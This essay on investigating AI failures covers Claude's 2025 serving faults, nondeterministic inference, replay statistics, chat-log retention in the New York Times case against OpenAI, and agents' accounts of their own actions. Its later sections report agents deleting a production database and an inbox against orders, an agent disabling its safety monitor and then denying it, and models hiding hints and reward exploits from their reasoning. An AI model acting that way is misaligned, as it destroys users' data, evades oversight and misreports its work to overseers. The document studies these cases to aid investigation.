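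Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The same model therefore reaches users by several routes, and a fault on one may not affect the others.

### The three faults

| Fault | Dates | Models | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September and reached every platform by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | Corrected the routing |
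| A speed-up on TPUs produced wrong tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August | Not published | Reversed the change |
| A compiler error corrupted the choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | Reversed the change, then replaced an approximate step with an exact one |

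The first fault arose while Anthropic was preparing servers for a context window of a million tokens. Some ordinary, shorter requests went to those servers and got worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why the answers were worse. On 29 August a routine change to how it balanced traffic between servers sent many more requests there.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted was much smaller, but each person sends many. Even at 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted if the system routed each request independently. But the routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. As a result, some people got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.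 The share of requests misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

The second fault was easier to see. A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A question in English could get an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it deploys a change.

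The third fault had a longer history. To write each token, the system ranks the possible tokens by probability and picks one at random from the top of the list. Claude is too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads it over dozens. This makes exact ranking slow, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter.

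In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens as most probable, and the top token was dropped. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had hidden for eight months. The approximate ranking sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together).

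### When the examination changes the fault

The compiler bug was very hard to diagnose because, according to Anthropic, it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Engineers wrote a short piece of code that triggered the bug on a TPU, but the same code gave correct results on a CPU.

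Anthropic doesn't say why the debugging tools made a difference. A likely reason is that such tools make a program save intermediate results, so the compiler arranges the steps differently and the error may not arise. In the murder case with the steel probes, the search added false wounds to the skull, whereas a debugger can make a real fault disappear. A clean result with the debugger on is therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent.

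After a long investigation, Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4. It sensibly reversed the change there anyway, but whether Sonnet 4 ever had the bug is still unknown. The final fix also left the system slightly different from the one that ran before August, because exact ranking can admit or exclude different tokens near the cut-off.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more harmful changes outside the weights, two of which overlapped. One was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Engineers had trouble reproducing this because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when they tested the public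 version. They took over a week to find the cause.

The other two changes were a lower default for how long the model reasons and an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction, but scores fell by 3% on one of a broader set of tests run during the investigation.

### Three faults at once

In 2025 each fault had its own symptoms, which appeared at different rates on different platforms, so together the complaints looked like random deterioration. Complaints jumped on 29 August because a traffic change had made a fault from 5 August much worse. The change seemed routine, and Anthropic didn't immediately connect it with the complaints. An investigator looking for recent changes would naturally have suspected the two deployments of the previous few days.

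Anthropic's count of the faults rose as it learned more. On 9 September its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two. The second ran from 26 August to 5 September and affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On 12 September Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault, and the report of 17 September described three faults. The two TPU faults began within about a day of each other, so engineers may at first have taken them for one.

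Sorting the complaints by platform and model would have helped narrow down the cause. For example, neither TPU fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI, so of the three faults, only misrouting could explain a bad answer there. For a complaint about Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own platform, the investigator would need to know which server and chip handled the request, and how many other requests were processed with it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list routing configuration as evidence to collect, and a saved checkpoint doesn't contain it.

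Anthropic's regular tests didn't detect the deterioration, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that nobody has reported as feedback, so the engineers couldn't look at many of the failures they were trying to reproduce. The conversations they could read came largely from people who had complained, which made them a poor sample for estimating how common a fault is.

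### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even a healthy system can give different answers to the same prompt, most obviously because it picks tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the system always picks the most probable token, yet users still get different answers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. When the company added the same eight numbers in randomly shuffled orders, it got 102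 different totals.

This happens because a server combines requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and the kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) divide up the work according to the batch's size. When few requests are waiting, a kernel may split one long sum into four parts so that more of the chip is busy. When the server is full, it may do the whole sum in one go. Each user's answer therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service, which neither the user nor a later investigator can normally see. People often blame the GPU instead, because it does many calculations at once and they may finish in an unpredictable order. But when the company multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator doesn't help, as Hydari and Iqbal point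 out, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The company then rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical.

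### Reproducible serving and its cost

The first version of this fix was slow. A job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that SGLang, a popular serving program, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. One request for a reproducible answer could still force its whole batch onto the slow kernels. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), that cut the server's output by 56%.

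By November 2026, the slowdown from making outputs reproducible had shrunk much further. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast kernels and holds constant only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving. The built-in reproducible modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

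They also measured the effect of load by giving a Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero, first eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. With normal serving, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. An operator who watched only the average would have seen nothing unusual, and an investigator looking into one of those 33 answers could have got a different result by testing when the load was lower.

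Reproducible modes don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the exact scores that a model gives to possible next tokens when the server does the same work in different ways. One of their tests closely resembles an investigator's replay of a saved transcript. The model originally wrote its reply one token at a time, but a replay may feed in the whole text at once, which can change the order of the arithmetic. For a small Llama model on vLLM, only 53 of 384 scores matched exactly in the normal setting, while all 384 matched in the reproducible mode. For a small Gemma model, every reproducible mode they tried failed some comparisons, and one matched only three of 384. These figures overstate how often the text would differ, because a tiny difference in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged. Qin and colleagues also built a serving program with a computer-checked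 proof that such differences can't occur. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, though it is slower than normal serving.

*BlockLock* (2026) may take less compute when an investigator needs only one answer. It fixes the size and layout of the batch around a single protected request and uses ordinary kernels. But to repeat an answer from an ordinary server, the investigator would need a record of the original batch, which operators would have to keep.

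Switching on a reproducible mode after a failure makes the reruns agree with each other, but not necessarily with the original. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes. A system that always did the arithmetic in one fixed way might trigger such a bug every time or never, and if it never did, the consistent reruns would wrongly suggest that there was no bug.

### What a hundred clean replays can tell an investigator

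If an investigator can't recreate the original run exactly, the alternative is to run the prompt many times and count the failures. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, 100 replays will miss it with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The investigator needs 299 replays to bring that below 5%. In the Feynman test, "New York City" appeared in 0.8% of runs, so 100 independent replays would miss it about 45% of the time.

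Clean replays are still some evidence against a fault. Suppose the investigator initially thinks that a fault appearing in 1% of replays and no fault at all are equally likely. After 100 clean replays, the probability of the fault falls from 50% to about 27%, and after 300 it is about 5%. If the investigator has no particular rate in mind, 100 clean replays make rates above about 3% implausible.

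This arithmetic fails if the replays aren't independent. Suppose somebody in early August 2025 had tested Sonnet 4 for the routing fault by sending the same prompt 100 times within one conversation. Because the routing was sticky, nearly all the requests would have gone wherever the first one went. The chance of missing the fault would have been close to 99%, not the 45% that the formula gives for 100 independent requests at a rate of 0.8%.

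The replays also have to run under the conditions that produced the failure. In the worst hour of 31 August, there was only about a 3% chance that 20 independent requests would all miss the routing fault. On 20 September, after the fix had reached every platform, even a million requests would not have triggered it. Similarly, an engineer who replays prompts one at a time will never see a bug that appears only in larger batches.

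### Searching until something fails

The opposite error is to search for a failure and then treat it as typical. Chance alone can produce such a failure. Suppose a fault occurs in 1% of runs whatever the wording, and an investigator tries 200 versions of a prompt, once each. The chance of at least one failure is 87%. If the investigator reports only the version that failed, that version will seem to break the system, although it is no more likely to fail than the other 199. Running it a few hundred more times would correct the mistake, as long as the investigator leaves the original failure out of the count.

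Fresh runs don't help if the rewriting really did make the failure more likely. Suppose that after many revisions the investigator has a prompt that fails 60% of the time, and the rate holds up in new tests. How often the system fails in ordinary use depends on what people actually ask:

$$\text{natural rate} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of real requests of type $i$ and $p_i$ is how often that type fails. If one request in a thousand resembles the revised prompt and no others fail, the natural rate is 0.06%. The test result is correct for that prompt, but it is a thousand times the rate that users experience.

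An investigator may have good reason to search like this, because a prompt that fails reliably makes the cause much easier to find. The short piece of code that triggered Anthropic's compiler bug served the same purpose, and Anthropic gave it to the engineers who had developed the approximate ranking. The code is evidence that the bug was real, but not of how many answers the bug spoiled.

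## Deleted and retained logs in the New York Times case against OpenAI

Measuring how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use requires records of that use. Most of these are chat logs, which the provider holds and may delete. One of the longest public disputes about such logs arose from a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and that other publishers have since joined. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) describes the publishers' allegation that the two companies built their AI using millions of news articles. The publishers also say that ChatGPT regurgitates their articles, meaning that it reproduces the text in its answers.

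OpenAI's training data can show what the company copied, and its output logs, which record users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers, can show how often ChatGPT regurgitates that material. The publishers found evidence missing from both.

### The erased search results

In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data. The publishers had to search it themselves, on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. OpenAI also gave them two virtual machines (computers simulated in software). According to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*, a TechCrunch article, the publishers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching from 1 November. On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines.

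OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the folder structure and file names. The publishers can use a search result in this case only if they can tell which part of the training data it came from, which the folders and names would have helped to establish. The gauzes in the de Berk case similarly survived, but nobody could show where they came from. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the publishers had to redo weeks of work at significant cost.

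MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes the publishers' letter to the court, in which they blamed OpenAI's engineers for the data loss but said they had no reason to think it was intentional. OpenAI replied on 22 November that the publishers had asked for a configuration change and that the drive was only a temporary cache. Both accounts can be true, because the engineers could have made a mistake while carrying out the change the publishers requested. Copying the drive before the change would have prevented the loss.

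The training data was intact, so the publishers could repeat the searches. They now think the searches were unnecessary. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, allege that OpenAI had already searched its training data for their articles, and that it handed over the results nine months after saying it couldn't do such searches.

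### The order to keep deleted chats

The dispute over output logs began in January 2025, when the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI stop deleting them. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to require "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court order, so she issued one.

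*Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI from 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order had no exceptions, though the court clarified its scope at a later hearing. OpenAI said publicly that the order covered consumer ChatGPT and API content. The order could not restore anything OpenAI had already deleted.

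The order kept OpenAI from honouring its promise to users to delete their chats. Until then, according to *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, a "Temporary Chat" disappeared once the user closed it, and OpenAI purged the history of a deleted account within 30 days. In a letter of 14 May, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order made it disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Wang replied at a hearing that the logs would not become public and that the order was "not forever" (*Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, Bloomberg Tax, 2025). In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand.

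OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep saving logs from accounts linked to roughly 90 web domains that the publishers listed, most of them apparently small news sites. The publishers presumably chose these domains because they suspected copying. If so, the newer logs would be useful for finding examples of copying but not for measuring how common it is.

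### Whether deleted chats differ from the rest

OpenAI argued that the deleted chats could add nothing because it still had tens of billions of others, but this is true only if the deleted chats resemble the ones it kept. In *Order*, a second decision issued three days after the first, Wang repeated an example from the January hearing in which somebody uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many people did this, the surviving logs would contain too few cases of copying.

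Suppose that a share $r$ of all conversations contain copied articles, and that the provider keeps a share $a$ of those and a share $b$ of the others. The rate in the surviving logs is

$$\frac{ra}{ra + (1-r)b} \approx r\,\frac{a}{b} \quad \text{when } r \text{ is small.}$$

As a hypothetical example, if users delete half of the conversations that contain copied articles and a fifth of the rest, the rate of copying measured in the surviving logs is about 0.5/0.8, or 63%, of the true rate. A larger sample doesn't correct this error, which would be the same with twenty billion surviving logs as with twenty million.

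Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)). This is a low standard, and people also delete chats for reasons unrelated to newspapers, for example because the chats are about their health or marriage, or because they like a tidy screen. Comparing logs awaiting deletion with logs that will stay would settle the question. Wang invited proposals for a comparison, and OpenAI later searched some of the logs under a court order for this purpose. The results are confidential, as is the share of all conversations that OpenAI has deleted, so outsiders can't tell whether deletion biases the retained logs, or by how much.

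### The sample of 20 million conversations

The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million with identifying details removed, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample.

In its objection of 24 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might support their claim. It argued that disclosing nearly all the others would expose users' affairs for no purpose. The objection has some merit, because the publishers need only the number of irrelevant conversations, not their contents, to calculate a rate. However, somebody has to decide which conversations are irrelevant, and the publishers had no reason to leave that to the company they were suing. In a letter to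 the court, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang found the logs relevant and the privacy safeguards adequate. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

By then OpenAI had delivered a version with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". A less redacted version arrived on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. According to the publishers, it still hid some of their own names and web addresses. Redacting a newspaper's address can make it seem never to have been there, because a search for it finds nothing even in a conversation that originally contained it.

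The publishers also complain that about 10% of the sample isn't what they selected. OpenAI replaced over a million conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The publishers put the first group at 5% of the sample, which would make the total about 9%. Their expert concluded that the sample now has too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages to answer a question, which is one way it could reproduce a recent article.

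A gap of 9% could matter for something this rare. If OpenAI's upper figure of 1,200 is right, another 1,200 relevant conversations among the 1.7 million missing ones would double the count. For that to be true, the missing conversations would need to contain relevant material at about twelve times the rate of the rest. That could happen if people deleted chats because of what they had copied, but the public evidence doesn't show that they did.

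In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers describe two existing collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, which also total 88 million. These collections avoid the problem of the replaced logs, but they contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, and a regurgitation rate calculated from them would probably be too high for ChatGPT after the filter was introduced.

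The July motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. It also asks the court to treat as established that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, and to tell the jury so. Imposing this finding as a penalty may be fair between the parties if OpenAI destroyed the evidence on purpose, but it wouldn't measure how often ChatGPT copied articles.

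OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" with their sanctions motion and of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026)). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. Rijo reported on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case, or parts of it, could be decided without a trial (*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026)).

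### How long providers keep conversations

OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user deletes them or chooses a temporary chat. In May 2026 it told the court that even material marked for deletion stays available for 30 days. It holds recent logs in searchable tables for that period, then deletes or compresses them for long-term storage. The publishers say that compression made tens of billions of logs unsearchable, so investigators may be unable to examine logs that still exist. Willison, in a post on the Temporary Chat article, says OpenAI's retention period for the API was 30 days before the order.

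Anthropic has the same 30-day default for API customers but keeps flagged conversations for up to two years. Some business customers of AI providers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after replying. If something goes wrong under such a contract, an investigator has to rely on any copy the customer kept.

It is reasonable for a provider to keep flagged conversations longer, because it needs them to deal with repeat offenders and improve its filters. But rates calculated from the remaining logs can be misleading, because flagged conversations are overrepresented in them.

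### An invented example of inflation

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A filter flags 90 of the harmful ones and 900 harmless ones, and the provider later deletes all the unflagged conversations. An investigator who correctly classifies the remaining 990 will count 90 as harmful, a rate of 9.1%. The true rate is 0.01%, so the rate in the surviving logs is about 900 times too high.

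Keeping the total count removes most of the error, and it takes one number and nobody's private messages. Ninety harmful conversations in a million is 0.009%. But this is only a minimum, because the filter missed some. To estimate how many, the provider can keep a random sample of the unflagged conversations, drawn before deletion begins. The estimated rate is then

$$\hat r = \frac{H + U\,k/n}{N},$$

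where $H$ is the number of harmful conversations among the flagged ones, $U$ is the number of unflagged conversations, $k$ is the number of harmful ones in a random sample of $n$ of them, and $N$ is the total.

Ten of the 999,010 unflagged conversations here are harmful. A sample of 100,000 will contain one of the ten on average. If it contains exactly one, the estimate is 100 harmful conversations, which is correct. If it contains none, which happens about 35% of the time, the estimate is 90, and if it contains two, the estimate is 110. All three estimates are close to the true number.

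A sample of 10,000 is better for users' privacy but gives a rougher estimate. About nine times in ten it contains no harmful conversation, and if it contains one, the estimate jumps to 190. It would still reveal a very bad filter. If there had been 1,000 harmful conversations and the filter had caught only 90, the sample would contain about nine of the 910 it missed.

### Privacy against preservation

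A deleted chat can't leak, and no court can order a company to hand it over. The people whose chats OpenAI had to keep were not parties to the lawsuit, and many had chosen a setting that promised deletion. Removing names doesn't fully protect them, since somebody who describes an unusual illness in a small town may still be recognisable.

Deletion is usually permanent, and the provider, whose own conduct may be in question, decides what to delete. Public sources are a poor substitute for deleted logs. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting to current incident databases is voluntary, so the databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, which could help explain why an attack on the agent succeeded.

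OpenAI's privacy objection was stronger against the preservation order than against the sample. Stein upheld production of the sample, reasoning that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business, so the users' privacy interest was weaker than that of people in an earlier case about wiretaps. This reasoning doesn't apply well to temporary chats, which OpenAI would normally have deleted. But the May 2025 order required only storage, and storing a chat in a segregated table is much less intrusive than giving it to the other side's lawyers.

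A narrower order might have satisfied both sides. The publishers had asked OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles and save the matches before deleting the rest. OpenAI said it had no technology for this. The publishers allege that it did, because an internal effort called Project Giraffe had built tools for detecting regurgitation. They also allege that by June 2023 the project had collected the 78 million conversations, which OpenAI had stripped of identifying details. If they are right, OpenAI could have saved the relevant chats and kept its promise to nearly everyone else. Those chats, combined with a total count and a small random sample, could also have supported a reliable estimate of the rate of regurgitation.

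In its advice on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft warns that privacy defaults such as minimal logging and short retention narrow the forensic record, and recommends reconciling privacy with forensic needs before an incident. This is fairly easy when the purpose is to measure rates. Explaining a particular failure is harder, because a 1% random sample has a 99% chance of missing the conversation in question, so an investigator depends on somebody noticing the failure and stopping the deletion in time. Even 30 days of retention, far longer than a cockpit recorder's two hours, can be too short. The routing fault in Claude had been running for exactly 30 days when Anthropic began to fix it, so with 30-day deletion, records of the first bad answers would already have been disappearing.

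## Asking an AI agent what it did

An investigator who lacks logs can ask the AI agent what happened. The agent will nearly always answer in fluent first-person prose that reads like a memory. But the underlying language model generates that answer from its weights and the text in its context window at the time, and the answer can sound just as confident when the text about the event is no longer there.

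### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes software from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) recounts the episode through Lemkin's posts. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. It then told him it had destroyed every version and a rollback was impossible. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked.

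Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that Fortune (2025) quotes, so we don't have to rely on the agent's account of it. Masad presumably had logs, though none appear to be public. The successful recovery disproved the agent's claim about the rollback. Lemkin could also have checked that claim at the time against Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes as saying that a rollback reverts database changes. Masad also said that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

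The only public evidence that the agent panicked is its own statement. Tom's Hardware reports that, when pushed, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission. SaaStr then repeated the panic, in quotation marks, in its own explanation of the deletion. People who delete the wrong thing often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing is likely to produce that explanation whatever happened inside it. Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, and the rating it gave is not a measurement either.

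SaaStr's claim that the agent tried to conceal the deletion has a similar weakness, because a false statement doesn't establish an intention to deceive. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad's more mundane explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That would explain why the agent lacked information about the rollback feature, but not why it claimed to have destroyed every version, unless it was filling a gap with something plausible.

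Restoring the data could also remove the agent's own record of how it lost them because, according to the guide, a rollback also reverts the "AI conversation context". The public record of the conversation consists largely of screenshots that Lemkin chose to post.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the chat, in which the agent runs commands to delete everything older than 15 February that isn't on a keep list. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent carried on, and she ran to her computer to stop it.

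The instructions, the commands and the ignored messages are therefore well documented. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. She had tested the agent only on a small inbox, and Fortune (2026) reports that she called this a "rookie mistake". Her explanation is plausible, but CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that no session logs or developer's post-mortem are public. An agent can also neglect an instruction that is still in its context. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, until it trained them to do better.

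Yue also posted the exchange that followed. She asked whether the agent remembered being told not to act without approval, and it replied that it did and had violated the instruction. If compaction had removed the instruction, the agent did not have it while deleting the emails. But her question had just put the instruction back into the context, so the agent would probably have written much the same apology whether or not it had the instruction earlier. It added that it had saved the rule in its memory file. Someone who read that file later might not realise that the agent had added the rule after deleting the emails.

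### How compaction removes evidence

When a conversation outgrows the model's fixed-size context window, OpenClaw compresses the older parts into a summary, as The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains, and the model continues from the summary. A summary of a long clean-up job will probably mention which emails remain, but it can easily leave out one sentence from the beginning. VelvetShark, a guide to OpenClaw's memory, notes that Yue gave her instruction in the chat and never saved it to a file.

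Long jobs may need several compactions, and each one can lose information. If an instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction (a made-up figure for illustration), it has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

The agent is still running while this happens. If somebody asks it about the first hour of the job, it answers from the summary, and it may be unable to tell that the summary left something out. A saved transcript can hold the full conversation, but it can also mislead, because an instruction it shows may no longer have been available to the model when it acted. An investigator who reads the instruction at the top and the deletions further down would naturally conclude that the model disregarded an order.

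These two explanations call for different repairs. Ezell and colleagues distinguish an agent's errors of understanding and decision from faults in its scaffolding, the code that prepares the model's input and handles its output. If compaction dropped the instruction, the fault started in the scaffolding. An investigator who relied on the agent's apology, which blames a decision, would look for the fault in the wrong place.

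### The files an agent leaves

OpenClaw transcripts mark each compaction, according to Gruber and Hilgert, so an investigator can at least see where the context may have changed. Their study, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat as the closest work to their own, catalogues many other files. The table lists the most useful of these files and the main gap in each.

| Evidence on disk | What it can show | What it leaves open |
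|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Messages, tool calls, their results, and any reasoning the model's provider returned | The exact context the model received |
| Settings file and its backups | Roughly which model and permissions applied at a given time | Changes that no backup captured |
| Memory files | Facts and rules saved for later use | Edits that the user made by hand |
| Records of scheduled jobs | Actions that no user message immediately preceded | Who originally wanted the job |
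| List of sub-agents | Tasks the agent handed to helper agents | Older tasks, since entries can disappear after an hour |

Some of these files are easy to misread. When the main agent gives a helper a task, the helper's transcript can label the instruction as coming from the user. An investigator who sees only that transcript could blame the user for an instruction the agent wrote. The main transcript can also include reasoning and tool results that never appeared on the user's screen, so it doesn't reliably show what the user knew. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, so the transcript can be recovered.

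A transcript contains only the reasoning that the provider chose to send. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries of the reasoning, and that Gemini also sends the original in encrypted form. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful, but an investigator who reads them is reading another model-written account instead of the original.

They suggest sorting each action into one of four groups: the user ordered it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous request, the agent started it unprompted, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. The public record shows that Yue had not approved the deletions from her inbox, but not whether the agent still had her instruction.

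### A false denial

OpenAI reported a clearer contradiction in October 2026. One of its agents had removed a safety monitor from a program it was working on. The agent later denied this to its user, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the agent as GPT-6 Astra.

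OpenAI says the agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had read a routine instruction as permission to weaken them. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation than it was for Replit's agent. It doesn't prove that the agent lied deliberately, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the agent had in its context when it answered. The company says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

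Replit's agent made the damage sound worse than it was, while OpenAI's agent denied an action it had taken. An investigator therefore can't correct for an agent's bias by assuming that it always plays down its mistakes.

### A correct method the model did not use

Researchers can test a model's explanation of itself more strictly when they can see some of its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, traced how its features influenced one another, and checked their findings by strengthening or suppressing those features in the real model.

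The researchers found that the model used two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

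The model's explanation described a valid way to add two numbers, and the answer was right, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the reply. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while training had separately produced a way of adding that nobody had described. The example is small, and the stand-in only approximates the model. The model also did the sum without written working. If it had written out the carrying first, those steps could have been part of how it reached the answer.

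### Do models mention the hints they use?

Reasoning written before an answer should be better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, since it can affect what the model does next. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested how complete this reasoning is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint switched a model to the hinted answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

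Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a wrong answer earned a reward if it matched a hint. The models learned to exploit this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

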